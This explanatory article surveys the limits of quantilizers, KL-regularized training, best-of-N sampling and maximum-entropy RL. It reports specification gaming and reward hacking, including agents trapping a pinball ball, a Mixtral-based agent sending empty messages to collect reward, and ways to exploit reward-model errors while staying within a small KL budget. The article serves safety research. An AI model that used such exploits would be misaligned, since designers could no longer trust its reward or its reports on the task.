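Rewarding an agent for action entropy therefore keeps it close to a uniform policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* questions whether staying close to such a policy makes sense, particularly when there are many actions. It is usually a bad idea for safety, since most of the movements a robot arm could make in a kitchen are ones no cook would make.

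A quantilizer can act deterministically. If nine drivers in ten brake at a red light and braking ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 brakes every time. Its action entropy is then zero, and the bound still holds.

Choosing uniformly at random among high-scoring options can be enough if the designer knows that few of them are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. Suppose n states have an observed reward of at least δ, and in m of them the true reward may be zero. An agent that spreads its time evenly over all n gets an average true reward of at least δ(1 − m/n). With 100 states, 5 of them corrupt, and δ = 0.8, this minimum is 0.76. With 80 corrupt states it falls to 0.16, so the randomness doesn't help much.

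*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from, and points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI's answer to a similar worry is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its task to a maximiser if doing so is very unusual under its base distribution. This works for an agent modelled on nurses, but is less reassuring for one modelled on AI engineers, because building maximisers is part of their ordinary work.

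### The bound gives little control over outcome entropy

Each action can be assigned its own harm, but outcome entropy depends on the whole distribution of results. Suppose people press a button that changes nothing 99 times in 100, and otherwise press a second button that puts the world in one of 1,024 equally likely states. The entropy of the next state is 0.18 bits. If the second button ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always presses it, so its action entropy is zero but its next-state entropy is 10 bits.

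The quantilizer's outcome entropy has a very high upper limit, 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, or 18 bits in this example. The limit holds because ordinary behaviour is a mixture whose distribution matches the quantilizer's a fraction q of the time, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. If ordinary behaviour had an outcome entropy of 3 bits, the limit would be 300 bits, which rules out almost nothing.

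### One draw for the whole plan, or one at every step

A quantilizer that draws a new action at each step loses much of its protection, because the limits on each step multiply. If each action is at most 1/q times as likely as under D, a sequence of T actions can be up to 1/qᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.1, a sequence of three actions can be up to 1,000 times as likely as under D.

For example, suppose a plant has three valves, and workers open each one on a tenth of shifts, independently of the others. Each open valve raises output, and opening one or two is harmless, but the plant floods if all three are open, which happens once in a thousand shifts. Opening a valve ranks first and makes up exactly the top tenth of the workers' behaviour at that valve, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each valve always opens all three and floods the plant on every shift.

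If the agent instead draws once from the top tenth of whole plans, it opens all three valves 1% of the time, two 27%, and one 72%. The flood is ten times as likely as with human workers, which is the most the bound allows.

The multiplication matters only for harms that depend on a combination of actions. If each open valve did its own separate damage, the bound would apply to each valve, and the total expected damage would rise at most tenfold however often the agent drew. But a designer who relies on that limit must be right that the harms simply add up, and the flood is the kind of case that designers overlook.

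Drawing a whole plan at once also limits how much the agent can improve on people's decisions. A draw from the top tenth of plans has a KL divergence from ordinary behaviour of at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the entire plan. If this is spread over a thousand decisions, most of them will be almost as people would have made them, mistakes included. In a long task, the agent generally can't be much better than people at each step and also stay within a small factor of their harm over the whole run. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

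### When ordinary actions have large hidden effects

Another case on MIRI's list is a base distribution whose ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. The bound is calculated from harm alone. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth a million and the other half do hidden damage worth a million. The benefits and damage of ordinary behaviour cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the damaging half.

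Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The demonstrations must be good enough that the average implicit reward under D is at least −k. If the implicit reward has an upper limit but no lower one, actions can be far worse than they look but not far better, and quantilizing is best. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the designer should either imitate people or maximise the explicit reward, depending on the numbers. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

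In an accompanying post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that fully autonomous tasks belong in the last group, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences later. That leaves narrower tasks, where the agent only needs to be somewhat better than people and the demonstrators have shown or written down everything important.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games where the explicit reward was a poor substitute for what the designer wanted:

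| Game | Recorded human runs | Explicit reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| One-legged hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

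The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human runs with the highest explicit reward. In all three games, they achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximiser did. They did less well against an agent that imitated all the runs, which is the more telling comparison. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer hopped substantially better than this plain imitator, but larger values of q made little difference, and the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator at driving and pinball. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable than these results.

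Pinball is the only one of the three games where the theory's guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Carey points out that the agents had a limited sample of human play and learned only an approximation of it. The sample may have been the larger problem, since the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games. The successful hopping quantilizer gained its advantage by imitating better runs, not by drawing actions at random. At each joint it applied the average of the movements it predicted, so it always did the same thing in a given state.

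### What a limit on average divergence allows

Developers of language models often use a softer version of the same idea, training the model to maximise reward minus β times its KL divergence from a base policy π₀, usually an earlier version of the model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, which gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), where R is the reward. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every response above its cut-off by the same factor, whereas this policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward and has no fixed limit like 1/q.

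KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor over everything the agent does, so a few responses can become vastly more likely without raising the KL divergence much. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of up to 6.6 bits and, in the earlier example, causes the one-in-a-million disaster at most once in ten thousand times. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 6.6 bits could cause it 38% of the time.

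*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can go when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. An agent can then get an arbitrarily high expected reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

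The construction takes the responses with a reward above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, so they contribute at least c to the expected reward. As t grows, the agent changes its behaviour less often, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero. For example, a reward model might give a reward of a million to a nonsensical answer that the base policy produces once in a billion times. An agent that produces it once in ten thousand times gains 100 points of expected reward for a KL divergence of 0.0015 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the answer's frequency only to one in ten million, for a gain of 0.1 points.

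"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the agent still behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. Training gives it an enormous expected reward, but its answers are on average no more useful than before.

A small q doesn't protect a quantilizer from that loss. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only the responses with a total score above t, which is how a quantilizer selects. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept responses falls back to that of the base policy as t rises, because nearly all the highest scores are due to error. Raising t also weakens the harm bound.

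Stronger selection does produce better responses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But errors that merely average out to zero don't guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones, and strong selection chooses middling ones.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is good evidence against catastrophic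 Goodhart in those two models, but the errors could still do harm. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that too much optimisation lowers true performance, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

In practice, the base distribution is a model that has learned to predict ordinary behaviour, so the bound limits harm relative to the model rather than to ordinary behaviour itself. If people cause a disaster once in a billion times but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it as often as one time in ten.

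Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a gap is hard to avoid, because a careful imitator can't rule out what it hasn't seen. Their proof considers an idealised imitator that weighs all computable hypotheses about the people it imitates and favours simple ones. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another in which they behave identically until some event that has never occurred, and maximise the agent's reward from then on. Both hypotheses fit the data so far equally well, so if the extra condition takes Δ bits to write down, the imitator gives the second at least about 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

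More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the proof shows that this happens extremely slowly. The idealised imitator can't be built, so the practical question is whether real language models also assign too much probability to simple, strange behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long and had a fixed total KL budget.

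With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages, each of which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because after a stretch of silence the base model predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less reliably. That budget corresponds roughly to selecting one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who was talking to them.

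GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, and so less divergence per token, contained empty messages at least as often. A limit per token is therefore misleading, much as a quantilizer's limit per step is, because a few early choices can determine the rest.

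Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrators have of taking it, so a limit on how far an agent departs from the imitator also limits how far it departs from people. The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's bound. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy.

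### Best-of-N sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where researchers developed many of these ideas, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-N sampling, a widely used technique for language models, comes close to it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the model writes N responses to the same prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. It needs no further training.

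Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a base model and returns the one that scores highest. It can return a response only if that response is among the N samples, so the response's probability is at most N times its probability under the base model. Best-of-N therefore has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. With N = 100, it returns a one-in-a-million response at most once in ten thousand runs. Its cut-off is less sharp than a quantilizer's, since the best of 100 samples falls in the top hundredth only 63% of the time.

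More samples bring more good responses, but also more responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the result as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of incorrect answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Incorrect answers score lower on average but vary more, and the balance shifts as one looks at higher scores:

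| Answers kept | Share of all answers | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Score above 1 | 40% | 62% |
| Score above 2 | 16% | 50% |
| Score above 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Score above 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

A little selection helps but a lot is disastrous, even though normal distributions are light-tailed. This happens because the size of the error depends on whether the answer is correct. Kwa and colleagues suspected this kind of dependence in real reward models.

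Not every reward model behaves like this. The tail-competition analysis distinguishes four patterns, and in one of them accuracy keeps rising with N. When accuracy does fall, it can start falling at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the same share as in real human data, and results got worse beyond N = 16.

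The simplest remedy is to stop sampling sooner. The tail-competition paper derives a warning sign that can be calculated from the reward scores alone, without knowing which answers are correct. It works best when the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two distinct groups. A warning would be most useful when incorrect answers score higher on average, but this one needs more study in that case.

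Other remedies keep N the same but rely less on the score when choosing a sample. Soft best-of-N, the subject of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws one of the N samples at random, favouring higher scores to a degree set by a temperature during use. In the example above, it would more often return an answer with a moderately high score, and such answers are more often correct. Regularised best-of-N, which *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* examines, picks the sample with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for departing from the base model. One version uses KL divergence as the measure of departure, so it penalises responses that the base model rarely gives.

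Developers can also distrust the scores themselves. According to earlier work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), averaging several reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it, and running several takes a lot of computation. The paper proposes a pessimistic correction that works with a single reward model and doesn't retrain it.

Every method that chooses among the same N samples keeps the N-fold bound, because the argument for it doesn't depend on how the choice is made. These methods can do better than the bound requires, but they can't make up for a bad base model. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in a thousand and the reward model rates that answer highest, best-of-100 returns it almost one time in ten. If an agent takes the best of ten at every step, a harmful combination of three steps can again become 1,000 times as likely.

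## Soft actor-critic on a pendulum, a hopping robot and a quadrotor

A quantilizer is random because its designer changed the rule by which it chooses. In reinforcement learning, designers more often let the agent keep maximising but add a reward for randomness, an approach called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Many researchers believe that this makes agents robust as well as helping them explore. The results of two experiments from 2025 seem to conflict on robustness. The added reward keeps robots away from danger in one experiment and steers a vehicle off its track in the other.

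### Paying the agent for action entropy

As before, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ)],

where r is the reward, α the temperature and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The logarithms in this section are natural, so entropies are in nats.

The agent also gets paid for entropy at future steps, so the worth of an action depends partly on how random the agent can afford to be afterwards. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for action a plus everything the agent can expect after it, including entropy payments. The soft value of a state is the most the agent can get from there on:

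V(s) = max Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s)].

This is the same kind of maximisation as for disordering potential, and the same steps give

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), with π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

The best policy therefore chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α is the temperature. A room with a single action worth 5 has a soft value of 5 at any temperature. A room with ten actions worth 4 each has a soft value of 4 + α ln 10, which is 4.23 when α is 0.1 and 6.30 when α is 1. The agent prefers the room with the worse actions whenever α is above 1/ln 10, or about 0.43.

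In a deterministic world without rewards or discounting, the soft value at α = 1 equals the result of Dima and colleagues' formula for disordering potential. Their agents avoid states where this value is high, whereas maximum-entropy agents seek them out.

As Choe and Kim (2025) explain in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, the entropy bonus common in other algorithms raises the entropy of the policy at the states the agent happens to visit, but gives the agent no reason to go to states where it could act more randomly later. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent that reason by making entropy part of the reward, and both of the 2025 results depend on this.

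The standard algorithm is soft actor-critic, or SAC, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a critic, a neural network that estimates Q(s,a), and an actor, a network that chooses actions:

1. The agent acts and stores what happened in a memory.
2. It draws stored steps from the memory and moves the critic's estimate towards r + γ[Q(s',a') − α ln π(a'|s')], where a' is an action that the current actor would take in the next state s'.
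3. It adjusts the actor to reduce its KL divergence from the exponential policy that the critic implies.

For continuous actions such as motor torques, the actor usually samples from a bell-shaped distribution, so it can only approximate the exponential policy. The designer can fix α or let the algorithm tune it until the policy reaches a target entropy. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this target is often minus the number of action dimensions.

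A negative target makes sense because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. An agent that chooses uniformly from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. An agent that must be very precise therefore loses points at every step.

### What Eysenbach and Levine proved

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave the first proof that maximum entropy RL makes agents robust. They imagined an adversary who knows the agent's policy and changes the reward or the world to make the agent do worse.

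Suppose an agent makes a single decision among discrete actions, and an adversary lowers the reward of each action by d(a), subject to Σ exp d(a) ≤ B. Because of the exponential, one large reduction uses up more of the limit than several small ones. The most harmful choice is d(a) = ln B + ln π(a), which lowers rewards most for the actions the agent takes most often. The agent then loses ln B − H(A) on average, where H(A) is the entropy of its actions. With B = 20, an agent that always takes the same action loses 3.0 points, and one that tosses a coin between two actions loses 2.3. The worst-case reward is the ordinary expected reward plus action entropy minus ln B, so an agent that maximises reward plus entropy at α = 1 also maximises its worst-case reward.

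The result about changes in the world is more complicated. The adversary may make transitions less likely than they were in training, up to a budget that is at least the policy's entropy summed over the run. A more random policy thus comes with a guarantee against larger changes. But to get good worst-case results on a reward r, which must be positive, the designer has to train the agent on a different, pessimistic reward,

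(1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(S'|s,a),

where T is the number of steps. The last term pays the agent for noise in the world. Together with the usual payment for action entropy, it gives H(A|s) + H(S'|s,A), the joint entropy of the action and the next state. The guarantee therefore applies to an agent that seeks disordered outcomes as well as random actions. A robot trained this way would have a reason to prefer a slippery floor. If the world is equally noisy everywhere, the term is constant and the designer can drop it.

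Eysenbach and Levine also trained agents on simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each trained policy's performance. Both SAC and an ordinary algorithm succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only SAC succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In another task, a robot pushed a puck, and the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps. Only the policy trained at the highest temperature performed well when the displacement was large.

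In a navigation task, SAC's policy was nearly deterministic while the agent passed heavily penalized areas and became more random once the agent was clear of them. An ordinary policy with the same noise added everywhere entered those areas.

The theorem is a weak basis for a safety claim, though. It gives a lower bound on the total reward of a policy that stays random in use, and an agent can earn a high total reward and still occasionally fall. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the robustness appears only at fairly high temperatures, and that their set of possible changes differs from the sets engineers usually consider.

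### Why an agent earns less near a cliff

In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues study how to keep an agent out of a set of failure states even if something disturbs its actions. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has no viable actions left, although it has not hit anything yet.

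A policy that takes only viable actions has an entropy of at most the logarithm of their number. The maximum is 1.39 nats per step with four viable actions, 1.10 with three, and zero with one. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore receives less reward next to a danger, where fewer actions are viable. Soft values include future entropy, so states a few steps away also lose some value, because some of the actions there lead towards the danger. The agent moves away from places with few viable actions even if it knows how to cross them safely.

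An action contributes to the agent's entropy only if the agent actually uses it. Massiani and colleagues compare this with counting the viable actions in each state along the agent's path. Two paths can have equal counts even though one runs closer to failure, because the count includes an extra action that leads to the brink of failure and that a sensible agent would never take.

They first tried the idea on a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the right-hand column is the target, and three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each step, and the shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. In one version, a fence stops the agent from stepping into the cliff, which leaves it three actions instead of four on the squares beside the cliff. As the temperature rises from 1 to 4 to 8, the most likely route moves further from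 the fence and takes longer.

Nothing can happen to this agent, so only the entropy reward can explain the detour. When the researchers removed the step penalty and rewarded entropy alone, an agent that started on the left headed for the top left corner and never went to the target, although it would have received the full entropy reward there forever.

### The penalty has to grow with the temperature

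Nothing in a real task blocks the actions that lead to failure, so designers subtract a penalty p from the reward when the agent fails. But the exponential policy still gives every action some probability, so an agent that samples its actions from this policy is never completely safe.

Suppose an agent at the edge has two actions that are equally good except that one leads to a penalty of 10. At temperature α, it takes the penalized action with probability 1/(1 + exp(10/α)), which is about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 1, 8% at 4 and 22% at 8. At a temperature of 8, the designer needs a penalty of 80 to bring the probability back to 1 in 22,000.

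Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can push the probability of every non-viable action below any positive limit and bring the policy arbitrarily close to the one obtained by forbidding those actions. Above some finite penalty, the mode policy is completely safe, at least in the deterministic environments the proof covers. On the grid, the smallest penalty that makes the mode policy safe also rises with temperature.

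The timing of the penalty also affects how large it needs to be. If the agent loses control 50 steps before it hits the wall and receives the penalty only on impact, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the penalty to 8% of its full value at the moment of the mistake. The designer then needs to make the penalty 13 times as large or find a way to penalize the agent sooner. Extremely large penalties can make neural network training unstable.

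### Training without disturbance, testing with it

The researchers then trained SAC on two simulated robots, using ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and 25 training runs for each. The only disturbance during training was the randomness of the robots' own policies. To test each trained policy, the researchers ran the mode policy with random noise added to every action and counted how many of 100 runs the robot completed without failing.

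The pendulum starts upright, and the agent earns more reward the closer the pendulum gets to a lean of 40 degrees. The motor is too weak to hold it there, so an agent that tries for the full reward will make it fall. A fall, defined as an angle of at least 90 degrees, brings a 90-point penalty and ends the run. The hopper is a one-legged robot, and the agent earns reward for moving it forward and keeping it upright. The penalty for falling is 500 points in the paper's text but 300 in its list of settings.

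The table gives average success rates from the paper's appendix, which match its main figure for every setting that both cover. The noise is uniform, and the column headings give its maximum size as a percentage of the largest torque the robot can choose.

| Training temperature | Pendulum, 40% noise | Pendulum, 80% | Pendulum, 100% | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, 40% | Hopper, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
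| 0.1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 92% | 56% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 76% | 28% | 96% | 82% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 70% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 85% | 60% |

The effect on the pendulum is large and regular up to a temperature of 0.9. It occurs because, as the temperature rises, the pendulum leans less and stays closer to upright, where the motor has the most room to correct a disturbance. It earns less reward as a result. Since the mode policy has no action entropy, the pendulum's robustness in use comes from the position it learned to hold during training.

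The hopper's results are more uneven. A temperature of 0.4 does better than 0.5 under noise, but the main figure leaves out the row for 0.4. At a temperature of 1.0, the hopper falls in 11% of runs even without disturbance. Training runs at the same temperature also differ greatly. At a temperature of 0.8 and 80% noise, the success rate averages 58% with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so many of the trained hoppers must have fallen either almost always or almost never.

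Some of the hopper's improvement may not be useful, because the success rate measures only whether the robot fell. At higher temperatures it hops more slowly, and in some training runs it learns to stand still and collect the reward for being upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, which is true, but the robot is meant to hop. It would be useful to know how much of the improvement remains among the robots that still hop.

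Designers often lower the temperature gradually during training so that the agent ends up close to maximising reward alone. Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters, because the agent would move back towards the edge.

### An agent that prefers the hopeless state

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) starts with a small problem in which the entropy bonus leads the agent to the wrong state. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1 at each of two steps. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 ends the run with a reward of 1, and anything else ends it with −20. In the bad state, every number ends the run with −1.

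An agent that cares only about reward goes to the good state and then picks a number near zero. Soft values give a different answer. The actions are continuous, so an integral replaces the sum, and without discounting the soft values at a temperature of 1 are

V(good) = ln(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

V(bad) = ln(2 e⁻¹) = −0.31.

The bad state has the higher soft value. Its reward is 2 points lower, but the agent can pick any number there, while in the good state it has to stay within a window a tenth as wide. The odds of going to the bad state instead of the good one at the first step are therefore 10 exp(−2/α) to 1, if we ignore the tiny contribution of the −20 ending. The odds are even at α = 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87, and below that temperature the agent prefers the good state.

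| Temperature | Soft value of the good state | Soft value of the bad state | How often the random policy goes to the bad state | Where the mode policy goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 0.05% | Good state |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 15% | Good state |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 58% | Bad state |
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 79% | Bad state |

The mode policy made the robots in the other experiment safer, but here it does worse than the random policy. At a temperature of 1, the random policy still reaches the good state 42% of the time, while the mode policy never reaches it.

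When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, it settled on the bad half of the range. Its bell-shaped policy fitted the narrow window poorly, which widened the gap between the two states. The trained policies gave soft values of −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad one. They also trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO was trained without a reward for entropy, and it found the right answer.

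A threshold such as 0.87 means nothing without the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the threshold doubles too.

At a temperature of 1, the −20 penalty for missing the window makes the agent prefer the bad state. If the penalty were only 2 points, the agent would go to the good state, because it could be careless there without losing much. Above about 2.24 points, it prefers the bad state. A designer who raises the penalty to make the agent careful would therefore make it abandon the task. Lowering the reward of the bad ending from −1 to anything below −1.30 would fix the problem.

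### Building the trap into any task

Zhang and colleagues then prove that someone can build such a trap into any task with continuous actions. They choose a state and insert an extra stop between it and each of the states that can follow. At each stop, one interval of actions continues to the original next state and another interval leads to a new dead end. If Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ the value of the dead end, the soft value of the stop is

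α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two intervals. By adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward, the builder can give every stop any soft value, and so make the agent's policy at the chosen state anything at all. A reward-maximising agent ignores the dead ends and behaves as before. If the builder does this at every state, the best policy by the maximum-entropy standard becomes the worst possible policy in the original task.

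The agent makes this mistake even after learning everything perfectly, so more exploration or more data would not help. But the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks are like this, and the traps only work when the dead ends allow a far wider range of actions than the way forward does.

Such ratios are more realistic than they sound when there are several controls. Suppose a drone stays in the air only if every control is within a particular quarter of its range, and staying up earns 1 point more than crashing. At a temperature of 0.2, a drone with two controls crashes 9% of the time, because the crashing actions take up 15 times as much of the action space as the safe ones. With four controls, they take up 255 times as much, and the drone crashes 63% of the time.

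### The vehicle, the quadrotor and the quadruped

In the simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC at a temperature of 0.2 and PPO without entropy payments, five times each. They report the results as learning curves. PPO did better on three tasks that demand precision:

- A vehicle has to follow a curved track at high speed, controlling its steering and throttle.
- A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to follow a simple path after a small disturbance.
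- A four-legged robot has to walk using eight joints.

SAC did better on the hopper, on a two-link arm that has to swing up and balance, and on a task where the agent has to get around a wall. PPO stopped in front of the wall because going straight towards the goal earned reward at first.

SAC quickly learned a simpler version of the quadrotor task, in which the agent controls only the overall thrust and the pitch. In the full version, where the agent sets the speed of each of the four rotors, SAC always failed while PPO succeeded. One would expect this if the share of safe actions shrinks as the number of controls grows, although the full version is also harder in other ways.

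SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so the learning curves alone can't show what went wrong. The researchers therefore trained an additional critic on the same data as SAC's own, but without the entropy bonus. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's critic gave higher values to steering further away, because the policy could be very random in the states that followed. The additional critic gave high values only to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, which is what PPO had learned to do. At a similar moment for the quadrotor, SAC applied too little thrust to stay up.

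The researchers also changed SAC to use the additional critic's values whenever the two critics disagreed strongly. The modified agent steered and braked back onto the track, and the quadrotor followed its path. This is the best evidence that the entropy bonus caused the original failures. The researchers don't offer the modified version as a practical algorithm, since it requires good estimates of both values everywhere. SAC's usual automatic tuning, which applies one temperature to all states, helped on some of the precise tasks but never enough to outperform PPO.

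### When the payment keeps an agent safe

Both studies describe the same mechanism. An agent rewarded for entropy avoids states where only a few actions are acceptable. This entropy bonus makes the agent safer if those states lead to an accident, but less safe if it must pass through them to recover. A pendulum can tolerate many torques when upright but not when leaning, so the bonus encourages the agent to keep it upright. When a vehicle is at the edge of its track, only a few actions bring it back, but in the grass beyond, all actions are about equally bad, so the agent can act completely at random.

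The reward the agent receives after an accident also matters. In Massiani and colleagues' grid, an agent that falls into the cliff stays there forever, and all four actions have the same effect, so it receives the maximum entropy bonus of ln 4 at every step. With their discount factor, this adds up to 27.7 nats, or 222 points at a temperature of 8. The agent receives the same bonus at the target, so only the penalty and the reward lost by walking distinguish arriving from falling.

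This problem did not arise with the pendulum and the hopper because their runs ended when they fell. Massiani and colleagues point out that ending the run acts as an extra penalty that grows with temperature, because the agent loses all its future entropy rewards. This holds only while those rewards are positive. If a task demanded so much precision that the agent's entropy was negative, the agent would avoid negative rewards by ending the run early.

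The rewards in Zhang and colleagues' vehicle and quadrotor tasks included no special penalty for entering a state from which recovery was impossible. They subtracted points for distance from the goal or path, and in the quadrotor task also for tilting. A large penalty for entering an unrecoverable state might have kept SAC on the track, since making the bad outcome slightly worse was enough in their small example. Nobody seems to have tested this on the vehicle, but the hopper, which appears in both studies, provides a hint. Zhang and colleagues found that in the ordinary version of the task, the entropy bonus led the hopper to lean forward riskily during training, which helped it learn to hop. With the heavy penalty for falling, it slowed down or stopped.

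An agent may also take longer than necessary, because it receives an entropy bonus at every step. Choe and Kim trained one to cross an empty grid where the shortest route takes 10 steps. At a temperature of 0.002 it took 10.03 steps on average and hardly varied its route. At 0.003 it took 148 steps, and at 0.004 it took 206. When they estimated the entropy bonuses separately from the reward and discounted future bonuses by a factor of 0.9 per step instead of 0.99, the agent took under 12 steps even at 0.004. This change probably makes the agent less safe, because a loss of options twenty steps ahead then counts for only 12% of its full size, so the agent has less reason to stay well away from a cliff.

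A designer could try a different temperature for each state, low where precision matters and high elsewhere. But the designer, or the algorithm, would have to know which states need precision.

### Errors in the critic

So far the agents had estimated the value of their actions roughly correctly. Hussing and colleagues show that a high temperature can also make these estimates worse. They gave SAC a problem with a single state, where an action is a number between −5 and 5 and the reward peaks at −2 and 2. The agent could learn only from a fixed set of actions between −3 and 0, so it had no information about the peak at 2.

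At a temperature of 0.1, the critic overestimated actions it had no data on, but the actor seldom chose them and settled correctly on the left-hand peak. At 0.15, the actor spread over the whole range. The critic then had to base its estimates on its own estimates for actions missing from the data. These grew without limit, and the actor shifted away from both peaks towards actions with inflated estimates. An agent that can collect new data would discover some of these errors, but on a real robot it may have to try the bad actions to do so.

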